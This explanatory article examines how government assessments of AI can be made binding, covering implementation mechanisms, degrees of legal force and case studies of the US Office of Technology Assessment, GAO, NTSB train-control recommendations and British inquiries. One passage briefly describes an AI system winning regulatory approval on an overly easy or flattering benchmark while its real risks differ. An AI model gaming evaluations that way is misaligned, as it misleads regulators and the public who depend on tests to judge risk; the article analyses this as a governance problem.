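# Making government-commissioned assessments of AI systems binding

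## What a government assessment is and what makes one binding

A government assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a study, test or audit that a government orders or requires to learn what an AI technology can do and what harm it may cause. The practice is older than AI. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies on its behalf. Since 2023, several governments have opened offices that test AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US Commerce Department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

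Usually nobody has to act on the results of a government assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI in the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union. Six of these provisions are in binding law. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The study leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, so its count describes governments that must deal with models from abroad.

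A separate rule, called an implementation mechanism, makes an assessment more than advice. It specifies what must be done in response to the assessment, who must do it and by when.

### Studies, tests and audits

The broadest kind of assessment is a study of a whole technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, writes such studies, often at a committee's request, and has covered 5G networks and AI in health care. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines a technology assessment as an analysis of a technology's direct, indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy. A committee can use such a study to decide where research money should go or whether to draft a law, but not to find out whether the model that one company plans to release next month is dangerous.

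An assessment requires testing a particular system. Testers give the model tasks and measure how well it does them. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), both developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Tests differ widely in what they measure. Security testers look for ways to break into a system, while human uplift tests measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Uplift tests bear most directly on misuse, yet Schwab and colleagues found them only twice in their sample.

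An audit of a developer covers the company as well as its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose such audits for companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. An outside auditor would use non-public information to check the company's safety and security claims and measure its practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of a model miss much of the risk, because thieves may steal a poorly guarded model and a company may use a model internally that it never releases. They also warn that AI systems change so often that a conclusion can mislead within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them fail. A law that followed this advice would not let a developer rely on last spring's result for this autumn's version.

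All three kinds can produce findings and recommendations. A finding is a claim about the facts, for instance that a model helps untrained people with a dangerous procedure. A recommendation is advice on what to do about it. Lawmakers can attach consequences to either. When they attach consequences to a finding, the law itself sets the remedy and the assessor stays out of policy, whereas attaching them to a recommendation also gives the assessor a say over the remedy.

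Some assessments contain no recommendations. In its technology studies, GAO offers "policy options", which it addresses to policymakers in general and does not endorse. It keeps recommendations for its other reports. Because the options don't name who should act, no one in particular is responsible for carrying them out. Tests have a similar weakness when no one has set a pass mark. Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues read name a type of test without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure, so a tester could report a score without settling whether the model had failed.

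### The six parts of an implementation mechanism

In an invented case, a government testing office gives a new model to volunteers with no training in biology and asks them to plan ten steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. A second group does the same task with only a search engine. Specialists mark the plans, and the volunteers with the model get six steps right on average, compared with two for the others. The office finds that the model gives real help with a dangerous task and recommends that the developer withhold it until safeguards have closed the gap between the two groups. The table shows the parts of one possible mechanism for this case.

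| Part | What it settles | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the process | The developer notifies the office that it plans a release |
| Addressee | Who must act on the assessment | The developer |
| Deadline | By when | 60 days for the office to test, then 30 for the developer to act |
| Default rule | What happens if a deadline passes and nobody has acted | The developer may release the model if the office is late |
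| Sanction | What a breach costs | A fine |
| Appeal | Who can challenge the result, and where | The developer, in court |

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) contains a similar checklist for judging AI laws. The checklist covers whether people can identify the duty and any exception to it, and whether the law provides for corrective action, sanctions and routes for review.

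The default rule, which determines what happens if the government doesn't finish an assessment on time, gets less attention than the sanction but can matter more. A bill that two members of the US House introduced in November 2026 would require a federal review before a powerful model's release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. Under the opposite default, the developer would have to wait until the review was finished.

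A developer may go to court after an official has stopped a release, or the official may have to go to court first. Under a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge to do so, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The prospect of an appeal also affects the assessment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), on the licensing of AI models under US law, cites a 1983 ruling that requires agencies to examine the evidence and give adequate reasons for their decisions. An office that provided only a score, without explaining why six steps out of ten is too many, would probably have trouble defending a ban.

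### Five degrees of force

Mechanisms also differ in how much they demand, and the invented finding leads to quite different work at each degree.

The weakest degree is publication only, where the office publishes its report and the law requires nothing further of anyone. The developer may release the model the next day, and any pressure on it has to come from newspapers, customers, insurers or legislators. The Office of Technology Assessment worked this way. Many rules require even less. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined oblige anyone to send the result to a named authority.

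Under a duty to respond, the developer must answer the recommendation in public by a set date, but it may refuse to follow it. A letter saying that the company has considered the advice and will release the model as planned fully satisfies the duty. The government must publish the answer, and must follow up if the developer doesn't send one. The resulting record prevents the developer from claiming that it did not know if someone later misuses the model.

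A comply-or-explain rule makes following the recommendation the default. The developer must either add the safeguards and submit the model for a second test, or publish its reasons for not doing so. For example, it might argue that the volunteers could have found the same steps in a textbook. The government must then judge whether those reasons are sound. If no official has that job, the rule is effectively a duty to respond in more detail.

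A gate forbids an action either until an assessment is complete or until the model has passed it. If completion is enough, the developer may release the model on the day the office signs its report, however bad the finding. If the model has to pass, the developer must keep improving the safeguards and resubmitting the model for tests until the volunteers' advantage falls below the threshold. The government must set that threshold beforehand and test on time. Keeping the threshold current is hard because, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* expects, an AI agency will need to revise its rules often, and US law generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules for comment before adopting them. A gate on release also leaves the company free to use the model internally.

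At the strongest degree, the consequence is automatic. Once the office certifies its finding, the developer's permission to offer the model lapses without a minister's decision. The developer must withdraw the model at once, even from existing customers, and can only appeal. The government must notify the developer, enforce the withdrawal and hear the appeal. An automatic consequence can also favour the product being assessed. In England, when NICE, the body that assesses medicines, recommends a medicine, the health service must pay for it. The drawback of automatic consequences is that a mistaken test does damage before anyone has reviewed it.

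An assessment can be more or less binding in practice than it is in law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force. Conversely, a legally binding gate gives the government little more than advance notice if it opens by default after 60 days and the testing office is too small to finish in that time.

### Licences, public money and purchasing

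A government can withhold a licence, a grant or a contract, and it can attach a gate or an automatic consequence to any of them. Licences, grants and contracts differ in whom they reach.

A licensing requirement applies to everyone who wants to carry on the activity. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation, which would require a developer of frontier AI to get a regulator's consent, deserves serious consideration. It also lists groundwork that governments should do before they apply such regulation to frontier models.

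Conditions on public funding bind only those who want the money, but they can change their behaviour when evidence has failed to. Scared Straight, an American programme that sent at-risk teenagers into prisons for a day, did not keep them out of jail and in some cases made them more likely to end up there. Governing magazine reported that many states kept the programme anyway until the Justice Department warned that they could lose federal funds. A government can also consider evidence in its spending decisions without making payment depend on it. *Reframing Evidence based Policy* (William T. Grant Foundation, 2018) records that the US Office of Management and Budget made research evidence one factor in funding criteria. A funding mandate, such as the one behind NICE, is much stronger because it creates a legal duty to pay for whatever the assessor recommends.

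Purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the government. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, for example, requires tests before release and again after a major update to the model. Brundage and colleagues still want purchasing rules to require audits, with the strictest terms for health and defence. A regulator with existing powers over a developer's customers can have a similar effect. Schwab and colleagues note that central bank guidance in the United Arab Emirates requires licensed financial firms to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The bank has no general power over AI developers, but a developer that wants those firms as customers has to accept the review.

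### Influence without obedience

An assessment can matter even if no one has to obey it. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven ways of using research, and writers on the subject now mostly work with three of them. Instrumental use means applying the evidence directly to a decision. Conceptual use means that the evidence changes how people think about a problem. Symbolic use, which some call tactical or political, means citing the evidence to justify a position one already holds.

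The invented finding could be used in all these ways without a mechanism to make it binding. The developer might add safeguards because of it, which would be instrumental use. Brundage and colleagues report something similar from real tests, in which AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release and the developers dealt with them. Conceptual use would occur if legislators began to ask what a model adds to an amateur's abilities, where before they had asked only how clever it was. Symbolic use would occur if a minister cited the testing programme as a reason to put off a law, which the minister could do even if nobody had read the results.

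Weiss thought conceptual use was the most common kind among officials, who "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", according to a 1977 article quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends research for policy's sake*. She explained why ten years later in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a speech telling American evaluators that they had been writing for a "benevolent despot" who did not exist. Several parties with conflicting interests share most decisions, and no evaluation answers every question they face. Many decisions also build up from small steps in different offices, so nobody ever stops to look for a report. The people who run a programme are seldom the main users of an evaluation of it.

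A mechanism's trigger and deadline create the moment of decision that Weiss found missing, and its named addressee has to read the report even if its contents are unwelcome. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) lists "imposed use", where a mandate requires people to use evidence, as a fourth category. A mandate can secure a decision but cannot make the addressee think differently, and Weiss's work suggests that research often has its effect by slowly changing how people think.

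### What force does to the assessment

The more that depends on a result, the stronger the incentive to bias or suppress it. The American school drug programme D.A.R.E. is a well-documented example from outside AI. In 1993 the research institute RTI presented early results showing that D.A.R.E. failed to reduce drug use and did worse than programmes with far less public money. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), D.A.R.E. publicly attacked the study and lobbied the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) to quash it. NIJ declined to endorse the report, but said it was following its peer reviewers and had not bowed to pressure. A journal published the study in 1994. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance later counted more than 30 evaluations that found negligible long-term effects on teenage drug use. Over 18 years, four presidents in a row proclaimed an annual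 D.A.R.E. day. *Just Say No DARE* (Rosenbaum, 2007) was still urging that the programme be ended or cut back sharply.

D.A.R.E. fought RTI's study even though it bound nobody, so keeping assessments advisory does not prevent pressure, and an advisory assessment can then be ignored as well. Legal force does give people more reason to influence the result, however, and AI tests can be manipulated in many ways. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how a system could win a regulator's approval with a high score on a test that had become too easy, or that someone had designed to flatter it, while its real capabilities and risks were quite different. In 90 of the 136 provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, the party under evaluation may evaluate itself. Testers may also feel pressure. Someone who knows that a borderline finding will take a product off the market the same day has a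 reason to understate it, while a competitor, or a campaigner who wants the model stopped, has a reason to push for a harsher finding.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait out a cooling-off period before moving to or from a company they might audit. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The auditor would choose the measures, and the company could correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. These protections take time and trained staff. If a shortage of testers causes a missed deadline, the default rule determines whether the model is released or kept off the market. Someone who fears what an assessment will find may therefore do better to try to cut the assessor's budget than to dispute the result.

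## The US Office of Technology Assessment: advice without a duty to act

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly because it wanted experts of its own. In the 1960s presidents asked Congress to pay for moon rockets, a supersonic airliner and missile defences, and much of the expert testimony came from the agencies that wanted the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican from Ohio, told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) concludes that Congress's rivalry with the executive branch did more to create the office than the environmental worries that first inspired the idea.

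Members also feared creating a rival to themselves. The bill's sponsors promised repeatedly that the office would not make policy, and one of them, Marvin Esch, said it was "not intended to make recommendations as to what course the Congress should follow". An early version of the bill let the president appoint four members of the governing board, but Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to remove that provision.

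### How the office worked

Under the 1972 Act, OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the houses with each new Congress. The director was a non-voting member. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study on their own initiative or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. In practice, OTA wanted the senior minority member's consent to every committee request, and the board had to approve each study before work began (Keiper, 2005, *Science and Congress*).

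The Act added an advisory council of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies. Some supporters had hoped these outsiders would warn Congress about technologies it had not yet noticed. The board sidelined the council almost at once. The board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs for his own subcommittee, and the board approved it without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975.

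The panels OTA assembled for individual studies had more influence. For a 1993 report on the costs of drug research, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. OTA's own staff wrote most of the later reports, but they consulted perhaps 2,000 outsiders a year. A typical project cost about half a million dollars.

*The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service, puts the office's budget at $2 million in 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 from 1985, though counts from the 1990s come to about 200, probably because they include contractors. OTA produced about 750 publications in just over two decades. A few hundred were full-length assessments, and the rest were shorter papers.

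A finished assessment set out several policy options with the arguments for and against each, and left the choice to Congress. One leading congressman objected to this, telling the New York Times that members needed "clear strategic advice". Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later defended the practice, arguing that many members of Congress don't want anyone to tell them what to do.

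OTA had only two of the six parts of an implementation mechanism, a trigger (the request) and a recipient (the committee that made it). The committee did not have to answer the report, hold a hearing or even read it. It had no deadline, so there was no default rule for missing one and nothing to punish or appeal against. OTA's reports could also take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that they too often came well after Congress had decided.

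### From a review of lie detectors to a law

The polygraph review is one of the best-known examples of OTA's influence. A polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner treats stronger reactions to certain questions as signs of lying. In early 1983 the Reagan administration was planning to test many more federal employees, to trace leaks and to screen people with access to secrets. Brooks, by then chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA to examine the evidence. The committee's senior Republican, Frank Horton, joined the request.

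The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, published in November 1983, covers only whether the test worked. It leaves out privacy, ethics, constitutional rights and even whether the test was useful. OTA relied on published research and did no experiments of its own. It reported that polygraphs detected lies better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates that might be significant. It found very little evidence that they worked for screening staff or job applicants.

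Screening is harder because most of the people tested are honest. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) gives an example in which an employer tests 1,000 people with a test that is right 95 per cent of the time, and 47 innocent people are wrongly labelled guilty. That figure fits a group with about 50 liars, since 5 per cent of the other 950 is 47.5. The test would also catch about 47 of the liars, so about half of the people it flagged would be telling the truth.

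The finding then became relevant to private business as well as the federal government. Private employers used the polygraph mainly for screening, and examiners were giving more than two million tests a year. The House passed a ban on private testing in the Congress of 1985–86, with exemptions for five industries, but the Senate ran out of time to act. In November 1987 the House passed another ban by 254 votes to 158, this time exempting two industries. Kennedy and the Republican Orrin Hatch introduced a Senate bill the next month.

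Their bill treated tests according to the evidence for them, regardless of industry. It banned the screening of applicants and random tests of existing staff. An employer could still request a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, but needed reasonable suspicion and could not punish anyone on the result alone. The committee's report quotes OTA's finding on screening word for word. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*, Kennedy cited OTA at the time of the vote for the claim that a quarter of examiners' conclusions were wrong. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act became law in 1988.

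The documents support the claim that OTA's study helped senators to justify, and perhaps to choose, the line between screening and investigation. Keiper's claim that Congress based the Act "in no small part" on OTA's findings is broader than the documents support, and they don't show that Congress would have left the polygraph alone without the study. Members had introduced almost 50 bills on private testing since 1973, and American Polygraph Association (1988), the examiners' own body, traced the Act to more than 25 years of bills and arguments. The Senate committee also had newer evidence, including testimony from the American Medical Association that the test did only somewhat better than chance. Twelve states already barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. Unions, civil liberties groups and several business associations supported the Senate bill, and their support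 may well have counted for more than OTA's memorandum, which was over four years old.

The Act also left out the people Brooks and Horton had asked about. It applied OTA's finding to shops and banks but exempted government employers, which the committee justified mainly by saying that the Constitution already protected public employees. The Energy Department stopped screening applicants and staff without a specific cause only in October 2006, 18 years after the Act (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The department said its new rules were closer to the advice in a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report.

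A less famous study seems to have had a more direct effect. In 1994 OTA reviewed a plan by the Social Security Administration to spend more than $1 billion on computers over five years. OTA thought the new equipment was sound, but found that the agency had not worked out how the equipment would improve services. Keiper reports that Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars. Congress had a spending decision to make, and the options fitted it. But according to *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, an article in The Scientist, OTA's reports had a clear, identifiable impact only "occasionally".

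### Neutrality and the closure of 1995

OTA learned to be neutral after a bad start. In its first years several board members placed their own aides on its staff. In 1977 the first director resigned, a Republican left the board complaining that Kennedy ran it as a "one-man operation", and the columnist William Safire called the office a "happy hunting ground" for Kennedy's people. The next director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring from the board. He then drew up his own list of subjects to study, including population growth, which angered Hatch. He left in 1979 after less than a year and a half. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, stayed for 14 years. He took his subjects from committees and kept OTA from endorsing legislation.

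The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, explains this neutrality as a way to survive in a legislature, whatever the personal views of OTA's staff. An adviser in the executive branch usually serves one president or minister and gains by supporting that person's programme. OTA served many committees, two houses and both parties at once, and any of them could damage it. If it had taken sides, it would have made enemies of people who might control its budget after the next election.

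OTA worked well for a while. In 1991, a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered it highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. It had survived a serious dispute in 1984 over a contract physicist's sceptical paper on President Reagan's missile defence plan. The conservative Heritage Foundation accused OTA of political bias over the paper, but judged its quality control as careful as that of other congressional agencies.

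Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and decided to start with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who managed the bill that funds the legislature, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving a smaller version of OTA into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of about $15 million a year. Henry Hyde, also a Republican, spoke in favour. Congress instead provided $3.6 million to close the office down. It never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law.

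*The Death of an Agency* (Bimber, 1998) argues that Congress chose to close OTA because it had a tiny budget, little public visibility and no constituency. Closing it let members look thrifty without fighting the powerful groups that protected larger programmes. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) attributes the missing constituency to OTA's neutrality, which made it few enemies but gave nobody a strong reason to defend it. It suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. Shortly before the closure, Kunkle warned that an office that avoided controversy "risks becoming invisible".

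Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to a political grudge instead. This explanation has some merit, since some Republicans had never believed OTA was neutral. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that its work on missile defence was "pernicious and distorted". But if the grudge mattered, taking sides is unlikely to have saved the office, because its critics already associated it with the Democrats, who had just lost both houses.

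OTA's weakness probably had more to do with procedure than with neutrality. Bimber observed, in a passage that Cato Unbound quotes, that OTA's contribution "was not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". The Senate report on the polygraph bill, for example, includes a Congressional Budget Office cost estimate under its own heading, as committee reports on bills routinely do. The committee quoted OTA because the finding was useful, but could have left it out. The Budget Office is also nonpartisan, and Congress kept it in 1995. Congress would have noticed within weeks if the cost estimates had stopped, but it could keep passing laws without OTA's reports.

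### The Government Accountability Office

GAO, which Packard had named as one possible replacement, later took over part of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which produced a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. By 2019 GAO had produced 16 technology assessments, and that year it opened a new science and technology office, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. GAO is also much harder to abolish because it is far larger. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, GAO had 3,250 employees and $589 million in 2019, while OTA had about 200 people and $22 million in its last year.

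Unlike OTA, GAO recommends specific actions to specific agencies when it audits government programmes. It later checks whether the agencies have acted, and it publishes the share of its recommendations that they have implemented. An agency can still refuse, but the recommendation then stays open on a public list, where a committee can find it before the next hearing or budget request.

GAO waits four years before calculating the share because many changes take that long. The 2026 figure therefore covers advice from 2022, a long delay in a field such as AI.

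A high rate can also be misleading, because it counts every recommendation equally. Suppose GAO examined a department that uses AI to check benefit claims and recommended four steps: completing its list of AI systems, naming an official to take charge of them, writing guidance for staff, and suspending the claims system until the department knows how often it wrongly refuses people. If the department did everything except suspend the system, it would have implemented 75 per cent of the recommendations, but claimants would face the same risk of a wrongful refusal as before.

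The rate also depends on which recommendations the auditor makes. An auditor whose success rate is public has some reason to ask for new guidance, which an agency can write in a few months, and to avoid asking the agency to give up a programme it values. Some agencies will also agree to changes they had already planned. A high rate may mean that the advice was good and the agencies listened, but to find out, one would have to separate the recommendations that were hard for agencies to accept from the easy ones and see what agencies did about each.

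GAO's technology assessments, which offer only options, don't enter into this count at all.

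## Train safety recommendations that waited for a law

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent them, but it cannot make rules. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, makes the safety rules for railways and can reject the Board's recommendations. However, the Transportation Secretary must respond to them, an advantage the Office of Technology Assessment lacked.

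### The duty to reply

Under the US Code, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation that the Board sends to the department. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for urgent recommendations. The Secretary can adopt all or part of a recommendation or refuse it, but must propose a timetable for any part adopted and give detailed reasons for any part refused. The Board publishes each recommendation and reply, and since 2024 it has had to put them in a free online database. Congress had imposed a version of the duty to reply by January 1975.

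The statute specifies what triggers a reply, who must reply and by when, but it sets no penalty for a late reply or a missed timetable and gives the Board no way to appeal a refusal. Congress has sometimes relied on its own oversight instead of penalties. The Secretary must send it a yearly report on airline recommendations that explains every missed date. In 2003 Congress also asked for regular reports on three other subjects, including level crossings, and told the Board to alert two committees if a report was 30 days late. The 2003 requirements ended no later than 2008.

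Only the Secretary must reply. The Board also sends recommendations directly to railway companies, but the same section of the code doesn't oblige them to answer.

### From Darien to Chatsworth

Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train when its driver fails to do so. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) describes how it works. Trackside units report the signals and switch positions to a computer on the locomotive, which also receives speed limits and permission to proceed from the dispatcher's office. The computer compares all this with the train's location. If the train is about to pass a red signal, break a speed limit, enter a work zone or run through a wrongly set switch, the system applies the brakes.

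Simpler devices of this kind date from the 1920s. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), regulators ordered railways to install them on a significant part of the network. Passenger traffic declined after the Second World War and the equipment was expensive to maintain, so regulators let railways take much of it out of use.

On 20 August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, and four people died. The next year the NTSB asked FRA to study whether it could feasibly require some form of automatic train control. The Board dates its campaign for PTC from the Darien crash, a claim that Railway Age's *PTC’s 50th Anniversary* mocked when the Board marked the anniversary in 2019. The 1970 request was only for a study, but by May 1987, after a commuter train and a freight train collided, injuring 153 people, the Board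 was asking for a rule requiring railways to install such a system. Counted from that request, the wait for the 2008 law was 21 years rather than 38.

The Board kept repeating its recommendation. In 1990 it put train separation on its first "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements. In February 1996 a commuter train and an Amtrak train collided near Silver Spring, Maryland, and eleven people on the commuter train died. The Board recommended that CSX, which owned the track, install PTC. In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch into a parked train and broke open a tank of chlorine. Nine people died, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes for almost two weeks.

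On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting (NTSB, 2015). President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later. The bill had begun in the House in May 2007, already with a requirement for positive train control (PTC). The House passed it that October, and the Senate passed an amended version six weeks before the crash. Several senators cited Chatsworth in the final debate. The crash probably hurried the two houses into agreement and made the requirement harder to oppose.

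### A deadline that moved

The Act required PTC on main lines that carry passengers, with limited exceptions, and on the largest freight railways' busier lines if they carry toxic gases such as chlorine. Railways had to submit plans by April 2010 and have the system working by the end of 2015.

The railways were nowhere near ready. By the end of 2012 they had spent $2.8 billion, but had installed only about a third of one essential type of trackside unit and fully equipped less than 1 per cent of the locomotives that needed it. Only one of the four largest freight railways expected to finish on time. GAO found that many of the system's more than twenty components were still in development. Commuter railways had trouble getting radio frequencies, and some companies worried that FRA had too few staff to check their tests and certify their systems. FRA asked Congress for the power to extend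 the deadline for individual lines. In December 2013, with the deadline still in dispute, a driver fell asleep and his train entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at 82 mph, killing four people.

Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and gave some railways that met further conditions until 2020, according to METRO Magazine. They met the 2020 deadline. In January 2021, NTSB (2021) announced that it would close its recommendations to three railways, including the one it had made to CSX after Silver Spring almost 25 years before. It had investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented. According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), almost 300 people died in such accidents over fifty years.

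The Act succeeded after decades of recommendations had failed, though it took twelve years. Its deadline was unrealistic for a system that railways were still developing, and the regulator had no power to exempt railways that had a good reason for being late. A legal deadline needs a procedure for extensions, or the legislature will have to revisit the law each time one is needed.

### The regulator's reasons

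FRA's head told Congress in September 2008 that the agency strongly supported PTC. But reports from 1994, 1999 and 2004 had all found that the safety benefits alone could not justify the cost, and FRA concluded that it could not defend an immediate requirement. Congress had asked for the 2004 report after hearing that newer technology might be cheaper.

When the Act required FRA to write the rule anyway, the agency published a new estimate covering twenty years. The figures below are present values, which give money less weight the further in the future it falls. A higher discount rate reduces that weight more.

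| Over 20 years | Discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $13.21 billion | $9.55 billion |
| Maintenance, as part of that cost | $8.41 billion | $5.48 billion |
| Total safety benefit | $0.67 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Deaths avoided, as part of that benefit | $0.27 billion | $0.18 billion |

Costs were about twenty times the benefits at either rate. FRA valued each life saved at $6 million, so its estimate amounts to roughly three deaths avoided a year. If each life were valued at $60 million and injuries at ten times FRA's figure, the costs would still be more than twice the benefits. FRA wrote that costs "would far exceed the benefits" but that the Act left it no latitude to do anything else.

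The estimate leaves out possible gains to the railways' business. Knowing exactly where trains are might let dispatchers fit more of them onto a line and let drivers save fuel by arriving just in time to pass another train. FRA thought fuel savings of $175 million a year were quite possible. It also calculated that if better service drew freight off the roads, safer highways could be worth $744 million a year by 2022. It excluded these sums from the main estimate because nobody had shown that the necessary refinements would work.

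Resor, Smith and Patel were far more optimistic. They estimated that equipping the large freight railways would cost $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion over five years and bring benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. On those figures PTC would pay for itself within about two years of full operation, so it is hard to see why profit-seeking railways would have needed a law to make them buy it. The railways' trade association commissioned a study that disputed the business benefits and warned that PTC could crowd out spending on other safety technology (Progressive Railroading, 2010). The association had a motive to be pessimistic because it represented the companies that had to pay. But in 2013 it estimated that the freight railways would spend about $8 billion, well above Resor and colleagues' range, and by then the railways had already spent $2.8 billion.

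GAO's check of FRA's analysis is more useful because GAO had no stake in the result. It found that some of the data were up to ten years old and did not trust the exact figures, but it agreed that costs probably exceeded benefits. It also thought that the systems railways were installing would produce few business gains without further investment. One freight railway expected to save an extra 1 to 2 per cent of its fuel by linking PTC to software it already had. According to FRA figures that GAO cites, 95 per cent of railway deaths happen at road crossings or to trespassers, and PTC does not prevent these, so the same money might have saved more lives if spent on preventing them.

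Congress may still have been right to require PTC, since a legislature can decide that passengers should not have to depend on one driver staying awake, whatever the balance of costs and benefits. But Congress doesn't seem to have answered the regulator's objection. Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the hearings and committee reports on the Act.

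### No mechanism, or a reasoned refusal?

For most of the period after 1994, the record supports the explanation that the delay occurred because FRA considered the recommendation and had a reason for disagreeing with it. The other explanation, that the NTSB had no way to make anyone act, would call for a different remedy.

FRA had the power to require train control. In 1998 it ordered every railway running between New Haven and Boston to equip its locomotives, because Amtrak was about to run trains there at up to 150 mph. It chose not to do the same across the country. A stricter duty to respond would not have changed that choice, since FRA had already explained it to Congress more than once, and a comply-or-explain rule would have produced much the same explanation. An automatic consequence, one of the stronger mechanisms, would have imposed PTC years earlier, but only by letting an accident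 investigator commit the railways to about $13 billion without having to weigh the cost. Under the duty to reply, the Board does not have to estimate what its recommendations would cost.

The lack of a mechanism explains other parts of the delay. FRA made its cost-benefit case in 1994, 24 years after the Board's first request. FRA's own history of the earlier decades describes railways that were close to bankruptcy and could not afford the equipment, which may be a good excuse but isn't a considered refusal. After 1994, FRA relied on voluntary adoption. It spent about $40 million on prototypes and in 2005 issued a standard meant to make new systems easier to approve. The prototypes mostly worked, but the railways had no binding deadline to install the systems and planned to do so very slowly.

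The Secretary could also have adopted only part of the recommendation, as the statute allows. The danger varied by route. Amtrak told FRA in 2009 that collisions were unlikely on its quietest routes, and FRA later let passenger railways leave out up to about 1,900 miles of track. A rule limited to the busiest lines would probably have given better value than the one Congress wrote, though FRA's published totals don't show whether such a rule would have paid for itself.

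### British public inquiries

British ministers set up public inquiries after disasters and scandals. An inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses to give evidence, and it usually ends with recommendations. The government decides which to accept. No statute requires the government to publish its reasons, or requires anyone to check whether it has carried out the recommendations it accepted, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2024) point out. The inquiry ends once it has reported, so it cannot send reminders as the NTSB did.

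Parliament has seldom followed up on public inquiries. The Institute for Government's *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations* (2017) counted 68 inquiries since 1990 and found that select committees had fully followed up six. The government had spent £639 million on inquiries over roughly the same period. The institute's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* describes a good example of follow-up, after the inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. The Commons health committee held a dedicated investigation. The health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later.

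However, the figure of six out of 68 measures Parliament's attention, and departments may have carried out recommendations that no committee asked about. According to the BBC's *Public inquiries not delivering change, report warns*, witnesses told a House of Lords committee that the report on the murder of two girls in Soham had led to improvements.

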